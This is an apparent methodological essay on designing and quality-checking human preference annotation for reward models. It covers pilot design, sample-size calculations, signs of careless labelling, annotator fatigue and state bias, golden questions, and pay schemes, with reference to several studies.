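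The criteria must also be separable. Yang and colleagues mention the halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression influences every score. An annotator who likes C's confident tone may also give C full marks for accuracy and clarity, so several scores record one opinion. A designer can detect this in a trial by checking whether scores on different criteria almost always rise and fall together. The same trial will show which criteria give nearly all responses the same score. These take time to score and add little to the ranking, though it may still be worth including a criterion for a rare but serious fault.

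Finally, these extra answers are worth collecting only if somebody will use them later. Error marks can train an automatic error detector, and written reasons can help a project check its annotators' work. A language model can apply a rubric to new responses, but it may not interpret the criteria as people do. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts and three language models judged the same research plans. The models agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found that a plan failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts found that it satisfied one.

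If the extra answers are mainly for auditing, a sample is enough. At the lawyers' speeds, comparing every pair and also scoring both responses with a rubric would take almost six times as long as comparing alone. Scoring only one pair in twenty would add about 25% to the comparison time and still show which faults are common.

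## Testing a format before use and watching quality during collection

A designer can run a pilot, a small trial before the main collection, to find out how quickly and accurately a particular group of annotators will work. The designer can't learn this from published experiments, because they used other people and other material.

### Running a pilot

A pilot to choose between pairwise comparisons and best-worst sets of four should use prompts and responses from the material the project will label, and annotators from the pool it will hire. Assigning annotators to formats at random prevents the more skilled or patient ones from ending up mostly in one format. Everything except the format should stay the same, unlike in Gooding and colleagues' test, which changed the display and the question together.

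Annotators need some practice before their labels count, or the less familiar format will look worse than it is. Trial sessions should be as long as real ones. In Shahriari and colleagues' study, free-text comments fell behind other formats only in the last quarter of the session, which a ten-minute trial would have missed.

Each format gets the same number of paid hours, because collecting equal numbers of labels would hide the extra time a slow format takes. At the earlier estimates of 70 seconds for a pair of chatbot responses and 146 seconds for a set of four, ten hours yield about 514 pairs or 247 sets, and the designer wants to know which is more useful.

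Some items need answers that experts have established with enough time and access to sources. Without these answers, the designer can measure agreement but not accuracy. The items should include hard cases, such as the terse correct answer B and the fluent wrong answer C, because annotators will get easy items right in any format. Reporting accuracy separately for clear and close pairs also helps, because best-worst sets skip the middle pair and so look more accurate overall.

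Annotators then judge some items again after several days, with the responses in swapped positions. Repeating items makes it possible to tell an annotator's own inconsistency from differences in taste between annotators. The delay makes it harder to remember the first answer, and the swap shows whether an annotator always picks the same side of the screen.

Finally, the designer trains a reward model on the labels from each format. This guards against choosing a format that produces many ordered pairs with little new information. The designer should test both models on the same pairs, ideally ones with expert answers, because Bansal and colleagues found that which model scored better could depend on the format used for testing. A pilot rarely yields enough labels to train a reward model from scratch, so fine-tuning an existing one makes more sense. Repeating the training on several random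 subsets of the labels shows how much the result varies by chance.

### How many judgements a pilot needs

Suppose annotators are right 75% of the time in one format and 70% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each format needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 judgements

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At 70 seconds per pair, 1,250 judgements take about 24 hours. Detecting a difference between 75% and 65% would take only about 325 judgements per format. Detecting one between 75% and 72%, which is roughly the break-even accuracy for a set of four chatbot responses, would take about 3,400.

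These numbers apply to independent judgements, such as one each from 1,250 people. Judgements by the same person are partly alike, because a careless annotator is careless on many items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard correction from survey statistics for groups of annotators who share working conditions. The same formula works for several judgements by one annotator. The required number grows by a factor of

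1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per annotator and ρ measures how alike they are. If annotators' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, ρ is about 0.05. With 25 annotators who each judge 50 pairs, the factor is 3.45, so their 1,250 judgements are worth only about 360 independent ones. Getting the full value takes about 86 annotators per format. Asking the original 25 for more labels can't make up the difference, because their judgements will never be worth more than 500 independent ones (25 / 0.05), however many they make.

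Reusing items has a similar effect. If all 25 annotators judge the same 50 pairs, the designer learns a lot about those pairs and less about the rest of the material. Using the same pairs in both formats cancels out much of the difference in difficulty, but a few prompts may happen to suit one format. Several hundred pairs with fewer judgements each are better if the experts have time to establish the answers.

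If every annotator uses both formats, in random order and on different items, differences in skill between annotators don't distort the comparison. However, using one format may affect how people work in the other, as may have happened with Song and colleagues' translators.

A simple way to account for these dependencies is to calculate one accuracy figure per annotator and compare the averages. A designer who treats all 1,250 judgements as independent in a standard test will often find differences that aren't there.

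A small pilot is still useful. With 300 independent judgements per format, the estimated difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about seven points, so the pilot can rule out a very bad format but can't show which of two decent formats is better. It also gives a good estimate of the time per label and reveals instructions that people misunderstand.

### Signs that a format is too demanding

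Annotators rarely report that they have stopped reading. The labels and times can suggest it, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Times stop rising with length | Plot each annotator's median time against the number of words | Some long responses fail in the first line |
| Long runs of one answer | Shuffle the annotator's answers and compare the run lengths | Similar items arrived one after another |
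| Only the middle or the ends of a scale | Compare with other annotators' answers to the same items | The responses really are all average, or all very good or very bad |
| Cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Give one annotator all three pairs, spread over the session | Each choice depended on a different merit |
| Choices follow position | Swap the responses when a pair appears again | Chance, if there are few pairs |
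| Choices follow length | Include pairs in which the shorter response is known to be better | Longer responses are often better |

Suppose the median time is 50 seconds for pairs with 200 words, 95 seconds for 400 words and 100 seconds for 800 words. People can't read 400 extra words in five seconds, so most annotators are probably skimming the longest pairs.

Runs of identical answers are easy to overinterpret. If an annotator makes 100 pairwise comparisons and the better response is equally likely to be on either side, there is a 31% chance of at least one run of eight or more identical answers. Many random shuffles of the annotator's own answers give the right baseline, because they preserve how often the annotator uses each answer.

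Cycles are only weak evidence of careless labelling. If annotators judge each of three pairs correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a cycle is p × (1 − p). That is 25% for random clicking and 19% for annotators who are right 75% of the time, so it takes hundreds of triples to tell the two apart. Some formats, such as ranking, also make cycles impossible. Even a random ranking of four responses is consistent, so the absence of cycles within a ranking is not evidence of care.

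The pilot makes all these signs easier to interpret. When annotators are randomly assigned to formats and judge the same material, and one format produces far more skimming or far longer runs, the format is the likely cause. The main collection has no second group for comparison, so the pilot's figures serve as the baseline.

### Does quality decline over time?

A format that works at the start of a project may stop working later. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, their native language. Each student labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop between the fourth and fifth. Kappa over the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as excellent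 by a common convention, so a project that calculated only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

Runs of identical labels also grew longer, averaging 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpreted the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot. But a modest change in the mix of tweets could also have lengthened the runs, since labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would form runs averaging about 1.6 even in random order.

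The time between the first and last student's label for a tweet explained the disagreement far better than labelling speed or tweet length did. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within one minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets with gaps of more than a day. The gaps grew as the project went on, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines made the students spread out their work. The students also got faster, but mostly before agreement began to fall, and kappa was only slightly lower for the longest tweets (0.73) than for the shortest (0.77).

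Near-perfect agreement within a minute is suspicious, however. Three students who each take around 10 to 20 seconds per tweet would have to start together and keep pace to finish so many tweets almost simultaneously. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting in the same room and talking. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and agreement later fell partly because the students started working independently. The tweets had no known correct labels, so the study can't show whether accuracy fell.

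In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found no such decline in much larger datasets. They examined about nine million annotations, collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk over three to nine months, and followed people who had completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
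| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking others' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual accuracy changed by only about three points on average, and people's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last 10% of tasks with an average error of 3.4%. Effort fell slightly in the image descriptions, where the share of distinct word pairs dropped from 82.4% to 78.4%.

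These tasks are easier to sustain than preference labelling. Each took three or four minutes, and anyone could check an answer against the image. The workers could also stop whenever they liked. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images reached 100 tasks, so those who tired of the work may have left before the analysis could include them. Because Hata and colleagues tracked accuracy over each person's whole time on a task, they could have missed a dip at the end of each session.

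Hata and colleagues suggest that projects can use fewer check questions once they have identified good workers. That seems reasonable for short tasks with visible answers. For long responses and a demanding format, it is safer to keep some checks throughout, calculate agreement for each batch, and show a few of the same items to some annotators early in the session and to others late. If the late answers are less accurate, shortening the sessions is a simple remedy.

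### Annotator state

Tiredness adds random errors, but an annotator's condition might also push their choices in a particular direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under stress or read distressing material for long periods come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They call this a rater state shift.

They argue that more labels wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose 20% of labels come from annotators in such a state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall preference for that response then rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15), for example from 50% to 53%, however many labels are collected. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds 0.12 to the score difference, and training the language model on those scores can magnify the effect. Agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem if they all work under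 the same conditions.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. The 20% and 15-point figures are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The planned pilot would check whether the proposed measures work by using them to assess the emotional style of three versions of one language model on 200 prompts, and it wouldn't study annotators. Testing the prediction most relevant to annotators, that their preference for validating responses grows with exposure, would require records that only companies have.

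A project can test the prediction with little extra work if it logs session length, breaks and the number of distressing prompts each annotator has recently seen, and assigns prompts at random. It can then compare annotators' choices on the same pair after light and heavy exposure to such prompts. A similar comparison could show whether a tiring format makes people favour short or agreeable responses, a question Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't discuss.

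### Known-answer questions

During collection, projects commonly mix in a few questions whose answers they already know, called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing them. The answer must be clear, because a wrong answer to a close question is weak evidence of low effort. The question must also look like all the others, or annotators will pay attention only when they recognise a test. The paper finds candidates by selecting the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain, and suggests that experts then review them. The review matters because a reward model can predict with high certainty that a fluent wrong answer is better.

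They tested the second criterion on 90 people from Prolific, who each judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Half the group saw golden questions that looked ordinary. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction such as "Please select Response 1". Everyone could earn a bonus for getting both golden questions right.

| | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed |
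|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful annotators from careless ones by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by 7. The four-point difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance, because with so few people and questions its standard error is at least five points. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well golden questions predict accuracy on close pairs.

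Two golden questions are too few to judge an individual annotator, because someone who clicks at random gets both right 25% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, that chance falls to 5.5%. Requiring all ten would be too strict, because it would fail 26% of annotators who get each question right 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of golden questions, up to a hundred.

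### Close preferences and repeated items

An expert can also check a sample of each annotator's ordinary labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works badly for preferences. In its model, an annotator judges some of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Suppose 60% of careful people, experts included, prefer A to B. An expert will then agree 52% of the time with a fully careful annotator and 51.6% of the time with one who is careful on only 80% of pairs. No realistic sample is large enough to distinguish these rates. If 90% prefer A, the rates are 82% and 75.6%, a difference that is easier to detect.

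In real datasets, one response is clearly better in some pairs, while in others the two are close. For three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of each annotator's labels to judge reliably whether that annotator was diligent, even under optimistic assumptions. If that much checking is needed, a company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

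One proposed check is to give annotators some pairs twice and count how often their answers match. This doesn't require annotators to share an expert's taste. If careful annotators repeat 95% of their choices, those who are careful on only 80% of pairs will repeat 86%, and about 70 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two groups apart.

But careful annotators may be much less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If that is normal for careful work, less careful annotators would repeat about 64%, and telling the groups apart would take more than 1,000 repeated pairs. The 68% comes from a small sample, so the figure for other material may be higher. A pilot can measure it before the project relies on this check. Repeated items also fail to catch habits such as always picking the longer response, because an annotator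 with that habit makes the same choice each time.

### Paying for quality

*How Humans Help LLMs* also analyses how to tie annotators' pay to such checks. One scheme pays a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, and another pays in proportion to the score. Under the threshold scheme, annotators who are sure of passing earn nothing extra by being more careful, while under proportional pay they always earn a little more.

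Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful everyone is. With n checked items, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 therefore cuts the loss to about 42% of its previous size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These results are for large n, so they don't show which scheme is better with only a few checks.

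The theory assumes that annotators adjust their effort to the pay scheme. Hata and colleagues found little sign of this when they randomly assigned 1,134 people different quality standards for having their work accepted. Those above the standard went on working as before, and those below it tended to leave. Rejecting work is different from paying a bonus, but the result suggests that checks may do more to select good annotators than to make people more careful. The Prolific experiment can't test whether annotators adjust their effort to the pay scheme, because both groups could earn the same bonus.

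Paying annotators more can't correct mistakes they don't know they're making. Someone who believes C's account of the Earth's orbit will choose C with or without a bonus. If the format is too demanding, a bonus may only make annotators spend longer on each label, which raises its cost.

### Checks when people want different things

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset collected with several checks. Its 3,603 annotators, from five countries, made 233,319 comparisons by picking the best of four responses. All annotators went through training and received $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The project also used attention tests and had people review the reasons annotators wrote for their choices.

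Annotators gave a written reason for 44% of comparisons. One preferred a response "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". That reason would be hard to write without reading the response, although a chatbot could write it for the annotator. Reasons take time to write and review. The project had no control group that labelled without giving reasons, so it is unclear how much they improved the labels.

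A reviewer can tell from written reasons, but not from agreement rates, that an annotator who disagrees with the majority still considered the responses. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and 70% of annotators prefer a secular reply while 30% prefer one that mentions faith. The 30% will disagree with the majority on every such prompt, however carefully they read. If the project removes annotators for low agreement, the remaining labels will look cleaner, but the reward model won't learn what the 30% prefer.

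Differences like this are common. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and found large differences in preferred values within each of the five countries. In their dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether a split in opinion recurs on similar prompts or looks like noise.

Golden questions avoid the problem only by excluding matters of taste. They can show whether an annotator notices a dangerous or nonsensical response, but not whether the annotator reads two good responses carefully. Choosing questions on which a reward model is confident doesn't guarantee that they exclude taste, because its confidence may only reflect what the majority likes.

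Even repeated items can mislead when the responses are too similar. Zhang and colleagues found that, for everyday prompts, only about 15% of ordinary sets of four responses included one that reflected traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they asked the language models for four responses with diverse values. When a set has none, an annotator who wants such a response has to choose among four they like about equally little, and may well choose differently the next time. If an annotator is inconsistent only on certain topics, it is worth checking the responses before removing the annotator.
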